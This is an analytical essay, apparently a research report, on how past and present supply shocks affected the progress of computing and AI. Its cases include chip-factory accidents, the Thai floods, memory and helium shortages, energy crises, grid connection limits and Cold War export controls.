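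A market fall that lasted a year or two would therefore probably slow AI noticeably without stopping it, and the leading companies would be affected later than the rest. A new AI winter would take more than that, because AI had few paying customers when officials lost interest in the late 1980s, whereas Anthropic alone now takes in $17 billion a quarter. The greater danger is a long period in which investors refuse to pay for expansion, because companies would have too little money to replace six-year-old servers as they started to wear out.

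## How long do the effects of damaged factories and chip shortages last?

A fire, flood or power cut at a factory leaves buyers without chips they have the money to buy, whereas a fall in funding leaves factories able to make more chips than buyers want. The best evidence on how long these shortages last comes from memory chips and hard drives, because they are standard goods whose prices are easy to follow.

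### Why small accidents can matter

Chip production is concentrated in a few places. In 1999, a single industrial park in Hsinchu, Taiwan, had 28 chip factories. In 2010, Toshiba and its partner SanDisk shipped about half of the world's flash memory, which stores data in phones and memory cards, and made it at one complex in Yokkaichi, Japan.

Chips spend months in production and pass through hundreds of steps, and an interruption at almost any of them can ruin the chips. Restarting is slow because engineers have to recalibrate the machines. After a blackout in Taiwan in the summer of 1999, a source in the memory trade told The Register (1999) that factories would need at least two weeks to make stable products again. The source thought the blackout might have destroyed as many as 11 million memory chips.

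Some materials come mainly from one supplier, even when they make up a tiny part of a chip's cost. The best-known example is a resin used in chips' plastic housings.

### The resin explosion of 1993

On July 4, 1993, a drum of solvent exploded at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, killing one person and stopping production of the resin. Tech Monitor reported that the plant had made 60% of the world's supply and that about 80% of all chips used this kind of resin. Twenty years later, the memory analyst Jim Handy put the plant's share at over 90% in an article in StorageNewsletter. The lower figure is more likely, because Sumitomo made only 46% of the Japanese output listed by the market research firm Dataquest (1993).

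Tech Monitor reported that the spot price of a one-megabyte memory module, which buyers without long-term contracts pay, rose from $33 to between $65 and $72 in little more than a week. Large computer makers had contracts, so their prices rose less. A newspaper report that Gwern Branwen quotes in the essay *Slowing Moore's Law* put their average price at $55, up from $37 in May.

Tech Monitor called this a panic, partly because other resin makers had spare capacity. Dataquest's figures only partly support that reason. Sumitomo had been making 7,500 tonnes a year, and its Japanese rivals could have added just 1,200 tonnes. Producers in Europe and America could have added more, but existing stocks were the main protection. American buyers had enough resin for eight to ten weeks, and Korean chipmakers had three months' supply of the finished compound. Memory prices had doubled because buyers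 expected a resin shortage that never came. Sumitomo restarted production after about four months, and the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* reported that the feared shortage would not happen.

DRAM stayed scarce until the end of 1995, mostly for reasons other than the Sumitomo explosion. PC Week's *DRAM Redux?* (1993) reported a shortage six days before the explosion, and demand for personal computers kept growing afterwards. Handy thinks that the explosion made a mild shortage severe, and that other causes made it last.

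DRAM prices later seem to have caught up after their slow decline during the shortage. They fell slowly until 1995 and very fast over the next three years. By Flamm's figures, the decline averaged about 40% a year from 1991 to 1998, close to the fastest pace he thought manufacturing technology could support, although a glut at the end of the period raised that average. Chipmakers had kept improving their technology during the shortage, so their costs kept falling while prices stayed high. Once new fabs opened, competition brought prices back down towards costs.

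### An earthquake and a flicker of the lights

The earthquake that struck Taiwan on September 21, 1999, killed more than 2,000 people but did little damage to the chip factories. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, was receiving a quarter of its normal electricity on the third day and full power on the fifth. Its output was 20% of normal on the fifth day and had reached 90% by the eighth. Its rival UMC wrote in *Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999) that it expected to lose about a quarter of its September revenue. Elsewhere in the science park, some machines slid or toppled because their owners had not bolted them to the floor.

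The Irish Times' *Earthquake may damage global chip market* reported that the price of a standard DRAM chip had risen from $4 in May to about $12 before the earthquake. It passed $20 two days after the earthquake, then fell to $10, less than before the earthquake. Tech Monitor found that most fabs were running again within four days and at full output within ten, much sooner than Korean and Japanese memory makers had expected. Later earthquakes have had even less effect. One in April 2024 reduced the world's DRAM output for the quarter by about 1%, according to estimates in I-Connect007's *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production*.

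In December 2010 a voltage drop cut power to part of Toshiba's Yokkaichi complex for 0.07 seconds. The plant was nearly back to normal in a little over two days. Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum that Toshiba had warned its flash shipments would be 20% lower for two months, which would have cut world shipments by 7.5%. Handy expected a loss of only 2–3%, pointing out in StorageNewsletter's *Toshiba NAND Fab Suffers Power Outage Last Week* that only a small share of a fab's wafers are inside a machine at any moment.

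Handy seems to have been closer. Contract prices for flash rose by 3–11% in the first half of December, according to DRAMeXchange's *1H’Dec. mainstream MLC NAND Flash contract price rebounded 3-11%* (2010). But in the next quarter, the industry shipped 13% more flash than in the previous one, and average prices fell by 3%. Even Toshiba's flash revenue rose, by about 8%, according to TrendForce's *1Q11 Sales Ranking of Branded NAND Flash Makers* (2011).

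A longer power failure at the same site in June 2019 did far more harm. It lasted 13 minutes, and Toshiba and Western Digital, by then its partner, expected to need a month to restore full production. Shilov (2019), in *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage*, reported that Western Digital lost about half of one quarter's flash supply.

The state of the market matters as much as the damage. Handy compared three events that interrupted flash memory production in 2007. Prices jumped by 54% after an earthquake in March but didn't change after another in July. When Samsung lost power in August, prices rose by 10%, but a glut developed within a month, and prices fell by about 90% over the next 16 months.

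### The Thai floods of 2011

Hard drive production recovered much more slowly. Floods spread across Thailand from August 2011 and reached the main drive factories in October. Thailand made about a quarter of the world's drives, according to *Thailand flooding could affect PC supplies, prices* (Robertson, 2011). Western Digital's *Form 10-K* (2012) gives a higher figure and puts the loss at about 45% of the industry's assembly capacity until February 2012. Western Digital had to close two factories. Its main rival, Seagate, kept its Thai factories open but struggled to get parts, because the floods also disrupted about half the production of the small motors that spin the disks.

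The industry shipped 174 million hard drives in the third quarter of 2011. Shipments were 29% below that level in the fourth quarter and 17% below it in the first quarter of 2012, according to CDRinfo's *HDD Prices Remain High Despite Industry Recovery From Flood* (2012). The shortfall over the two quarters was about 80 million drives, nearly half a quarter's output. The average price rose by 28%. By May 2012 manufacturing capacity had nearly recovered, but prices were still high.

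Backblaze, an online backup company that has published the prices it paid for drives, was filling more than 50 terabytes of new drives a day when the floods came, and had promised its customers unlimited storage for $5 a month. In two weeks the shop price of its usual three-terabyte drive rose from $129 to $349. The company told its employees, and then their friends and families, to buy external drives in ordinary shops, and it removed the drives from their cases.

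Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives* gives the cost of hard drives as $0.044 per gigabyte in September 2011. The cost rose to as much as $0.064 and did not return to $0.044 until September 2013. Over those two years the company spent $2.31 million on drives, about 30% more than the $1.78 million it would have expected under the earlier trend.

The next table adds figures from Klein's *HDD Cost/GB Calculated on 75,000 Drives* (2017) and Backblaze's later post *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, which runs to November 2022. None of the prices are adjusted for inflation.

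| Date | Cost per gigabyte | Average fall per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | $0.114 | |
| September 2011 | $0.044 | 30% |
| September 2013 | $0.044 | none |
| January 2015 | $0.038 | 10% |
| January 2017 | $0.028 | 14% |
| November 2022 | $0.014 | 11% |

Backblaze's later post gives $0.033 for 2017 instead of $0.028. Using that figure makes the decline slower before 2017 and faster afterward, but still no more than about half as fast as before the floods.

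If the cost of storage falls 30% a year, it halves about every two years. At that rate, it would have reached $0.022 by September 2013. The actual cost was twice that, so storage was about two years behind.

The delay then grew because the cost never went back to falling at its old rate. On the old trend, Backblaze would have paid its November 2022 price in late 2014, eight years earlier. The floods are an obvious possible cause because the trend changed exactly when they happened.

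### Did the floods slow hard drives down for good?

A flood that ended in 2011 can affect prices in 2020 only through something that it changed permanently. It did not permanently reduce factory capacity, since Western Digital was shipping as many drives as before by the second quarter of 2012, according to Channel Daily News. There is also little sign that repairs crowded out research. Western Digital (2012) reported in its letter to shareholders that it spent $1.1 billion on research in the year of the floods. This was another increase, though part of the increase came from a company it had just bought.

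The decline in storage prices may also have been slowing before the floods. According to Backblaze's first post, a gigabyte cost more than $1 million in 1981 and less than $0.05 in 2011, a fall of more than 40% a year. Backblaze's own costs fell by only 30% a year just before the floods. The two rates come from different kinds of purchase, so this is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

The technical explanation is stronger. A hard drive stores each bit in a small patch of magnetic material. If the patch has too few atoms, heat can flip its magnetic direction and destroy the data. Makers can use a material that holds its direction more firmly, but then the drive has trouble writing to it. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013), a planning report by particle physicists, who store enormous amounts of data, described these problems and concluded that 30 years of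 exponential growth in capacity per dollar was "almost certainly over."

Nine years later the physicists' next report, *Snowmass 2021 Computational Frontier CompF4 Topical Group Report* (2022), found that the amount of data per unit of disk area had largely stagnated. Manufacturers were instead adding more disks to each drive, which raises capacity but lowers the price per gigabyte much less than denser disks would, because every extra disk costs money. Density is better evidence than price on this question, since a flood, a merger or a change in demand can move prices even if the technology hasn't changed. Backblaze's 2022 post does report dramatic increases in density since 2009, but much of that gain could have come in the early years.

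The effect of mergers is harder to judge. Western Digital bought Hitachi's drive business for $4.7 billion in March 2012, a few months after Seagate took over Samsung's. The companies had agreed to both deals before the floods. The mergers left only three manufacturers, which had less reason to undercut each other. Seagate's profit was about 25% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2012. But regulators made Western Digital run the Hitachi business separately for at least two years, and a shortage would have raised profits with or without mergers. Backblaze thinks nobody can know what drives would have cost if the companies had stayed apart.

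Demand was weakening too. In 2011, 73% of the drives Western Digital shipped went into personal computers, and buyers were turning to tablets and phones, which use flash. Worldwide drive shipments fell from 657 million to 599 million in the year to June 2012. Western Digital blamed the floods, weak consumer spending and the move to mobile devices, without saying how much each mattered. Weaker demand should lower drive prices at first, but over time it leaves manufacturers with less revenue for research and new factories. Expensive drives may also have led some buyers to switch to flash sooner, which is probably the most plausible way the floods could have done lasting harm.

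A rough calculation can separate the effect of the floods from that of slower progress. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by about 11.5% a year from September 2013 to November 2022. If the decline had already slowed to this rate when the floods began, a gigabyte would have cost about $0.035 in September 2013 without them. It actually cost $0.044, and would have cost $0.022 if the old trend had continued. On a logarithmic scale, the floods and the high prices that followed would then account for about a third of the gap between $0.022 and $0.044, and slower progress for the other two thirds. If the slowdown came later, the floods' share is larger.

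The floods still delayed each later price on the slower path by two years. They caused a one-time shift in prices, while the slower decline probably had other causes. Hard-drive prices did not catch up afterwards as DRAM prices had, probably because manufacturers had few improvements ready to introduce when the shortage ended. The prices that Gwern Branwen recorded in American shops fit this. A three-terabyte drive cost $150 in August 2012 and $130 a year later.

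### The shortage of 2020–23

The chip shortage that began in 2020 had several causes rather than a single disaster. When the pandemic closed car showrooms that spring, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled orders for chips. People working and studying at home were buying laptops, screens and games consoles, so the foundries sold the capacity to electronics companies. Car sales recovered within months, but carmakers then had to wait behind other customers for chips. Many of the chips they needed came from older production lines, which few companies wanted to expand. Customers who feared running out then ordered more than they needed, which made the wait longer.

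In May 2021 Dell and HP warned that they might not be able to meet demand for computers. The chip industry's total output was at a record, but demand had grown faster than anyone could add capacity. Kathi (2021), in *Dell, HP warn PC prices could rise due to global chip shortage*, instead attributed the shortage to outbreaks and lockdowns that had slowed chip factories, and lockdowns did close some plants.

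Graphics cards were also in demand for mining the cryptocurrency ether, which meant earning it by doing calculations for its network. As the price of ether rose in early 2021, a card became worth much more to a miner than to a gamer. Nvidia launched its RTX 3080 card in September 2020 at $699. By the following spring, resellers commonly asked two or three times that price.

Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of GPU computing was halving about every 3.7 years in this period, so anyone who had to pay twice as much for a card lost about 3.7 years of progress, and anyone who paid three times as much lost almost six. The loss was temporary. Ether lost most of its value in the first half of 2022, and by the summer cards were selling at about their list prices. In September, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. By early 2023, the chip industry as a whole had a glut.

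Factory damage and chip shortages had no visible effect on the growth of compute used to train the largest AI models. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI used more than 60 times as much training compute for GPT-4, released in March 2023, as for GPT-3, released in 2020. Training compute therefore grew about 4.5-fold a year, close to the long-run trend.

One reason is that AI labs train their largest models on data-centre chips, not gaming cards, and cloud companies buy those chips directly from Nvidia in large orders. In that generation, TSMC made Nvidia's main data-centre chip and Samsung made the chips for its gaming cards, so the two did not compete for the same production lines. The labs also needed only a tiny part of the world's chip output and could pay more than most other customers.

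A moderate price rise would have made little difference anyway. If data-centre chips had cost 50% more, a lab with a fixed budget would have had a third less computing power. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that is a delay of about three months. Large models are released at irregular intervals, which could easily hide such a short delay, so their release dates don't prove that the shortage had no effect. University researchers were probably hit harder because they often used gaming cards.

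### The memory shortage of 2025–26

Demand from AI companies has caused the present memory shortage and pushed up prices, without any fire, flood or pandemic. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of storing AI-generated content, describes both this shortage and the Thai floods, which raised prices by cutting supply, as breaks in a long trend of falling storage costs. AI companies want flash drives as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked close to an AI processor. According to Micron, a bit of HBM takes about three times as much silicon as a bit of ordinary DRAM, so each wafer that a factory switches to HBM removes far more ordinary memory than it adds HBM.

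AI is the main cause of the memory shortage, though memory makers made it worse by cutting their own spending in 2023. Without the demand from AI servers and other business buyers that Herbst described, memory makers would have had plenty to sell. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says these companies use as little as 50% of their capacity in a deep slump and about 95% in a strong boom, which leaves almost none to spare.

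The shares of the memory shortage explained by AI demand and by the 2023 capacity cuts don't add up to 100%. For example, if factories can make 100 units of memory, AI buyers want 40, and everyone else wants 80, the market is 20 units short. Without AI demand there would be no shortage, so AI explains all of it. If the 2023 cuts had removed 10 units of capacity, the shortage would have been half as large without them, so the cuts would also explain half of it.

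A small shortfall in memory chips can multiply their price, because a company that has designed a phone or a server can't leave out the memory and will pay almost any price for the last few parts. The fivefold rise in the contract price of a standard memory chip therefore doesn't mean that supply is a fifth of what buyers want. Prices can also collapse when there is a small surplus.

Memory prices could fall before many new fabs open, because memory makers can raise output by converting existing factories to newer processes. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's newest DRAM process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than the one two generations earlier. Unlike hard-drive makers in 2012, memory makers have improvements to put into production, which makes a catch-up like that of the late 1990s more likely.

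The memory shortage is an outside shock to phone and computer makers, much like the floods, but AI companies largely caused it themselves and can afford the higher prices better than anyone else. If memory normally makes up a tenth of the cost of AI computing and its price rises fivefold, the same money buys about 30% less new computing power. A world stock that would have grown from 20 million to 60 million H100-equivalents in a year would then reach 49 million, leaving it a little over two months behind.

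## What happens when energy or an essential gas runs short?

An undamaged chip factory or data centre can still stop work because it has no electricity or has run out of an essential gas. Expensive electricity harms AI much less than not having enough. Energy problems come in three forms. Electricity can get more expensive but stay available. There can be too little for everyone, so some users have to switch off. Or the grid may have enough for its existing customers but take years to connect a large new one.

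### Why the price matters so little

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that an AI data centre drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, cost $50–60 billion. About $35 billion of that went to Nvidia. The table below uses the lower total, with Nvidia's share spread over five years and the rest over 15. It assumes that the data centre runs at full power all year. The last row is a rough guess.

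| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $7.0 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $1.0 billion |
| Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.5 billion |
| Staff, repairs and other costs | $0.5 billion |

Electricity makes up about 6% of the yearly cost, and less if one counts interest on the money invested. If the price of electricity tripled, the yearly cost would rise by about 12%. At the current growth of training compute, that would delay a lab with a fixed budget by less than a month.

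If a finished data centre had to wait a year for a power connection, its owner would bear about $8 billion in equipment and building costs without doing any computing, enough to pay for 15 years of electricity. In practice the owner would try to send the chips somewhere else, but the comparison explains why AI companies will pay double the grid price for power they can have now.

Electricity prices matter more for old chips, because once an owner has paid for a machine, electricity is a large part of its running cost. A big enough price rise could make it worth switching off the least efficient machines. Chip manufacturers worry more about power interruptions than about prices, since even a brief voltage drop, like the one at Toshiba in 2010, can disrupt production for days.

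### Three energy crises

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and some of its allies. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, and in early 1974 the British government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. Chip technology kept advancing. Intel launched the 8080, the processor in the first popular personal computer, in April 1974, and chipmakers moved from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit memory over the next few years. The oil crisis affected the industry mainly through the recession that followed. Nordhaus found a slowdown in his cost data for the following decade, but its timing is too uncertain to link it to oil.

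California's electricity crisis of 2000–01 affected Silicon Valley, the home of the American computer industry. A badly designed electricity market, a dry year for hydroelectric dams and manipulation by traders raised wholesale prices about tenfold in a year, and the grid operator ordered rolling blackouts on several days in 2001. Craig Barrett, then head of Intel, said the company wouldn't expand in Silicon Valley until the state had reliable power. The crisis probably changed where companies built more than how much they built, since Intel already had most of its large fabs in other states. Any effect on output can't be separated from that of the dot-com crash in the same months, and chipmakers kept introducing new process nodes.

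High prices were the main problem in Europe's 2022 energy crisis. Russia cut its gas deliveries, and in August the European gas price passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level before 2021. Some European cloud companies raised their prices. The clearest measured effect on computing comes from ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In December 2022 its operators lowered its processors' default speed. Together with an earlier settings change, this cut the machine's power use by about a fifth, and many programs ran somewhat more slowly.

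The European energy crisis had no visible effect on frontier AI. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the gas price peaked. But most large AI models were trained in the United States, where energy prices rose much less, so the episode is weak evidence of how an equally severe crisis there would affect AI.

### Neon and the invasion of Ukraine

Chipmakers need neon for the lasers in most of their lithography machines. These machines print circuits by shining ultraviolet light from the laser through a patterned mask. The laser gas is more than 95% neon, with small amounts of fluorine and either argon or krypton that produce the light. The gas gradually becomes contaminated, so operators must keep replacing some of it. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce in a different way, but even the newest chips need the older machines for many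 of their layers.

Steel mills separate oxygen from air and can collect neon as a by-product. Before the war, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, much of it from Russian mills. Both stopped production soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. The price of neon in China had already quadrupled in the few months before the invasion, and it then rose further.

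The industry had been through a smaller neon shock in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and prices rose by about 600%. In response, laser makers found ways to use less neon and to recycle it, and chipmakers began to hold larger stocks and buy from more suppliers. In 2022 these stocks gave chipmakers time to find replacement supplies, at first mainly in China. By October, the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from a new domestic source. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2022 shock also led chip factories to invest in recycling.

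No major chipmaker is known to have lost production for lack of neon, and world chip sales reached a record in 2022. But avoiding losses became easier in the second half of that year, because demand for memory chips collapsed and factories needed less neon and other supplies.

### Helium and the war with Iran

Helium is harder to replace. Etching, which removes material from a wafer to form transistors, heats the wafer, and uneven heat spoils the pattern. Helium conducts heat very well, so fabs blow it over the back of the wafer to keep the temperature constant. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) cites a Korean semiconductor professor who says current processes have no workable substitute. A manager at Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, estimated that 40–50% of the machines in a fab use helium, according to Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news service.

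Most helium comes from natural gas fields. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, according to US Geological Survey figures in Noon Post. All of Qatar's helium came from the Ras Laffan gas complex. The United States produced more, about 81 million cubic metres, but used most of it at home.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. Iranian drone attacks led Qatar's state gas company to stop production on March 2. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Later in March, Iranian missiles badly damaged Ras Laffan, and the company said the damage would reduce its helium exports by 14% and take years to repair.

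Most of the lost supply therefore came from the halt in production and the closed strait, rather than the damage. Together they cut off about 30% of the world's helium, whereas a 14% cut in Qatar's output removes only about 5%. *Qatar LNG won’t return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say* (Gnana, 2026) reported that about 17% of Qatar's capacity to make liquefied natural gas was still out of service by September. Yet *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (The National, 2026) reported that shipments to major Asian and European buyers would stay suspended into November and early December. If ships could pass safely, much of the helium could return long before engineers finish the repairs.

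The helium supply wouldn't return at once. Shippers move helium as a very cold liquid in insulated containers. These hold it for only 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes. Each container costs about $1 million, so there are few spares, and Chan reported that about 200 were stuck in the Middle East in March. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, expected the first months to be the worst, while suppliers moved the remaining containers to other sources.

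CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* (2026) reported that helium spot prices had doubled by late March and tripled by October. These figures overstate the increase for most chipmakers, because only about 2% of helium is normally sold on the spot market and contract prices rose more slowly. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, announced an average price increase of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

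### From Qatar to the United States

Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. In 2025 it got nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea got about 65% of its helium from Qatar.

Both countries turned to American suppliers. Wang (2026) found from customs data, in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, that by July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for all three countries in the title. Cailian Press reported that American helium exports had risen 70% since the start of the war.

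Other producers kept more of their helium for themselves. Russia, the third-largest producer, introduced export controls in April that will last until the end of 2027, according to The Deep Dive's *Russia Imposes Helium Export Controls Through 2027*. On July 10 China banned helium exports with immediate effect and no end date. China's commerce ministry said the country is a major importer and needed to protect its own supply (MOFCOM, 2026). China imports more than 85% of its helium, according to Trivium China's *China bans helium exports to protect domestic supply* (2026). It therefore has little of its own to sell, so the ban probably did more to stop traders from reselling imported helium than to reduce world supply.

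Chinese chipmakers had less protection from the helium shortage than their rivals. China had no state helium reserve when the war began, and the spot price there for the purest grade rose by 110%, according to Sinica Podcast.

The new arrangement has its own weak point in Wyoming, which produces about 20% of the world's helium, most of it from a single plant, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). An accident there during the present shortage would be much more serious than in a normal year. The American government couldn't make up the loss from its own stockpile, because it finished selling its helium reserve to a private company in 2024. In October 2026 it made helium an official critical material, which gives producers access to more federal finance, according to St. John's *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*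 (2026).

### Did chipmakers lose any output?

No large chipmaker is known to have lost significant production by early November 2026. *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks of war. In late June, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru, 2026) reported that Infineon and STMicroelectronics had seen no effect on their operations and that TSMC expected no significant effect. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had so far avoided broad disruption.

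The latest evidence is more limited. In November, Marketplace quoted a chemistry professor who had not heard of any plants shutting down. Polar Semiconductor said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries but did not report lost output.

One report, *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production*, suggests otherwise. In it, the head of China sales at VAT, a Swiss company, said that the shortage was already affecting production at his company and others. VAT makes components for chipmaking equipment rather than chips, and he gave no figures. Small slowdowns at less wealthy chipmakers could well have happened without being reported, since companies have little reason to publicize them, but a leading chipmaker would have found it hard to hide a large loss of production from customers who were already short of memory.

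Chipmakers got through partly because they could outbid other users and because suppliers put them, along with hospitals, ahead of less essential customers. *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) puts chipmakers' share of world helium demand at 10–15%, while a Moody's analyst told Petroni and Orru it was about a quarter. An expert cited by t.media put the net world shortage at about 15%, after allowing for the surplus before the war. If chipmakers use a quarter of the helium and lose none of it, a 15% shortage leaves everyone else with 20% less.

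The extra cost was small. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin in each remaining quarter of 2026. That includes the cost of precautions as well as more expensive gas.

Recycling and storage helped too. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, so it buys at most a fifth of what it would need without recycling. Korean chipmakers had about four months' supply, according to government figures cited by IBS Electronics. Suppliers also store helium underground. In 2025, Linde opened a cavern in Texas that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet, or about 85 million cubic metres. The world's chipmakers use less than 50 million cubic metres a year, even at the higher estimate of their share.

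These defences work best against a temporary shortage. Stocks run down, and some suppliers were already drawing on their storage caverns by October. But chipmakers can keep recycling helium and outbidding balloon sellers during a long shortage. If Qatar stayed offline for years, chipmakers would probably keep most of their helium, while other users would have to redesign their equipment or go without.

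### Taiwan's electricity

The war also threatened the power supply of Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan imports almost all of its natural gas, and before the war more than 38% of it came from the Middle East, according to IBS Electronics. Gas provides a little under half of the island's electricity, so Middle Eastern gas supplied nearly a fifth of its power. Taiwan normally stores only about 11 days' worth of gas. TSMC alone uses about 9% of the island's electricity.

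Taiwan therefore had to replace cargoes within weeks, whereas helium users had months, but it seems to have managed. Hutcheson's finding of no measurable loss in the first ten weeks covers power cuts as well as gas shortages, and in June TSMC still did not expect significant disruption. The price of imported gas is a smaller problem for TSMC, which is highly profitable and spends only a few percent of its revenue on electricity. If Taiwan itself were blockaded, however, no other seller could deliver the missing gas.

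### Waiting for the grid

For most AI companies, the main energy problem is getting connected to the grid. A utility has to check that its lines and power stations can serve a large new customer, and often has to build more. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, warned that the biggest new ones might wait up to seven years for a connection, far longer than a data centre takes to build.

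By late 2025 large customers, mostly data centres, had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 200 gigawatts. The grid's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. The requests are a sign that grid connections are scarce, but they are a poor forecast of demand. Many of the projects will never be built, because a developer can apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. Similarly, around 2000, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centres in Silicon Valley used far less power than their developers had said they needed.

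Some governments have stopped new connections. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. In December 2025 the Irish regulator decided to allow new ones if they provide their own generation or storage to match their demand. Rules like these affect where data centres are built more than how many are built worldwide, as long as other places still accept them.

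Companies can avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. In 2024 xAI filled a former factory in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months and brought in gas turbines on trailers because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. Local residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution. OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, also has its own gas plant.

So many companies have followed that turbines are now scarce too. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most large gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. That is about four years of production at the rate of 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026. Buyers who can't wait use smaller engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. These usually cost more per kilowatt-hour, but the buyers can afford them because electricity is a small part of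 their total cost.

Most of these limits come from inside the field. AI companies want power faster than anyone planned for, and the moratoria are a response to the growth of data centres. Slow permits and old grids are outside conditions, but they predate the AI boom, so they aren't shocks. The turbine shortage comes partly from AI demand, but manufacturers had also cut capacity after orders slumped in the late 2010s, and utilities around the world are buying turbines to serve homes and factories. Only the war in the Gulf, which makes gas more expensive and its supply less certain, is clearly an outside shock.

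### How far power limits AI to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the power available by 2030 would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 operations, if developers spread it over several sites. After including limits on chips and data, it estimated that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible, roughly 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. To reach that in seven years, training compute would have to grow slightly less than fourfold a year. In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, projected that the largest training runs would each draw 4–16 gigawatts by 2030, and that AI in the United States might need more than 50 gigawatts in total.

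Power looks like a tighter limit on the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the stock of computing power keeps tripling every year and chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, AI's demand for power will slightly more than double annually. By the end of 2030 it would be over 1,200 gigawatts, which is close to the combined capacity of all US power stations today and more than anyone expects to build by then.

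If AI instead reached 200 gigawatts by then, still an enormous expansion, the same gains in efficiency would let the stock of computing power about double every year rather than triple. It would end 2030 about 21 months behind the faster path. Power would account for only part of that delay, because tripling the stock every year would also require spending on chips to double every year, and the largest companies can already barely cover current spending with their own cash. Money might therefore run short at about the same time as electricity, or sooner.

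Existing grids have room for more demand, despite the queues to connect. They have to be large enough for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly use, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours a year. To cut back, a data centre could run on batteries or generators, or postpone some training. The calculation covers generation but not every local power line, so some sites would still have to wait for new lines.

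Power shortages will probably slow the growth of AI computing before 2030 but not stop it. Companies that generate their own power to avoid waiting for the local utility are also exposed to different shocks. A data centre with its own gas turbines may depend on a single pipeline, and it has no other supply if the gas stops.

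## What have export controls and trade restrictions done to computing and AI?

Governments aim export controls at particular countries, whereas a helium shortage affects everyone who uses helium. The controls often stay in force for decades, and they can slow the targeted country a great deal without changing the pace of the whole field, because a chipmaker that can't sell to one country will usually sell to another.

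### Computers behind the Iron Curtain

From 1950 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to limit sales of militarily useful technology, including computers, to communist countries. Soviet engineers had their own computer running by 1951, but in the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing its own designs. Soviet bloc factories delivered the first copies in about 1972, roughly seven years after IBM delivered the originals.

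In 1985 the CIA estimated that the West led the Soviet Union in microelectronics by four to six years, down from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s. That implies Soviet chipmakers covered about 16 years of Western progress in a decade. The CIA attributed this progress to Western equipment that the Soviets had bought or stolen. It had a reason to exaggerate the equipment's importance because it wanted stricter controls, but smuggling did occur. In 1983, for example, Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of a large American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union.

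The lag had other causes too. Soviet factory managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, so they lost money if they stopped a line to introduce a better machine. Copying also causes a delay, because engineers can't start until the original exists. Factories then have to learn to make the copied design cheaply. East German engineers had samples of a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, only about two years after Japanese companies began mass production, but East German factories never made it in large numbers.

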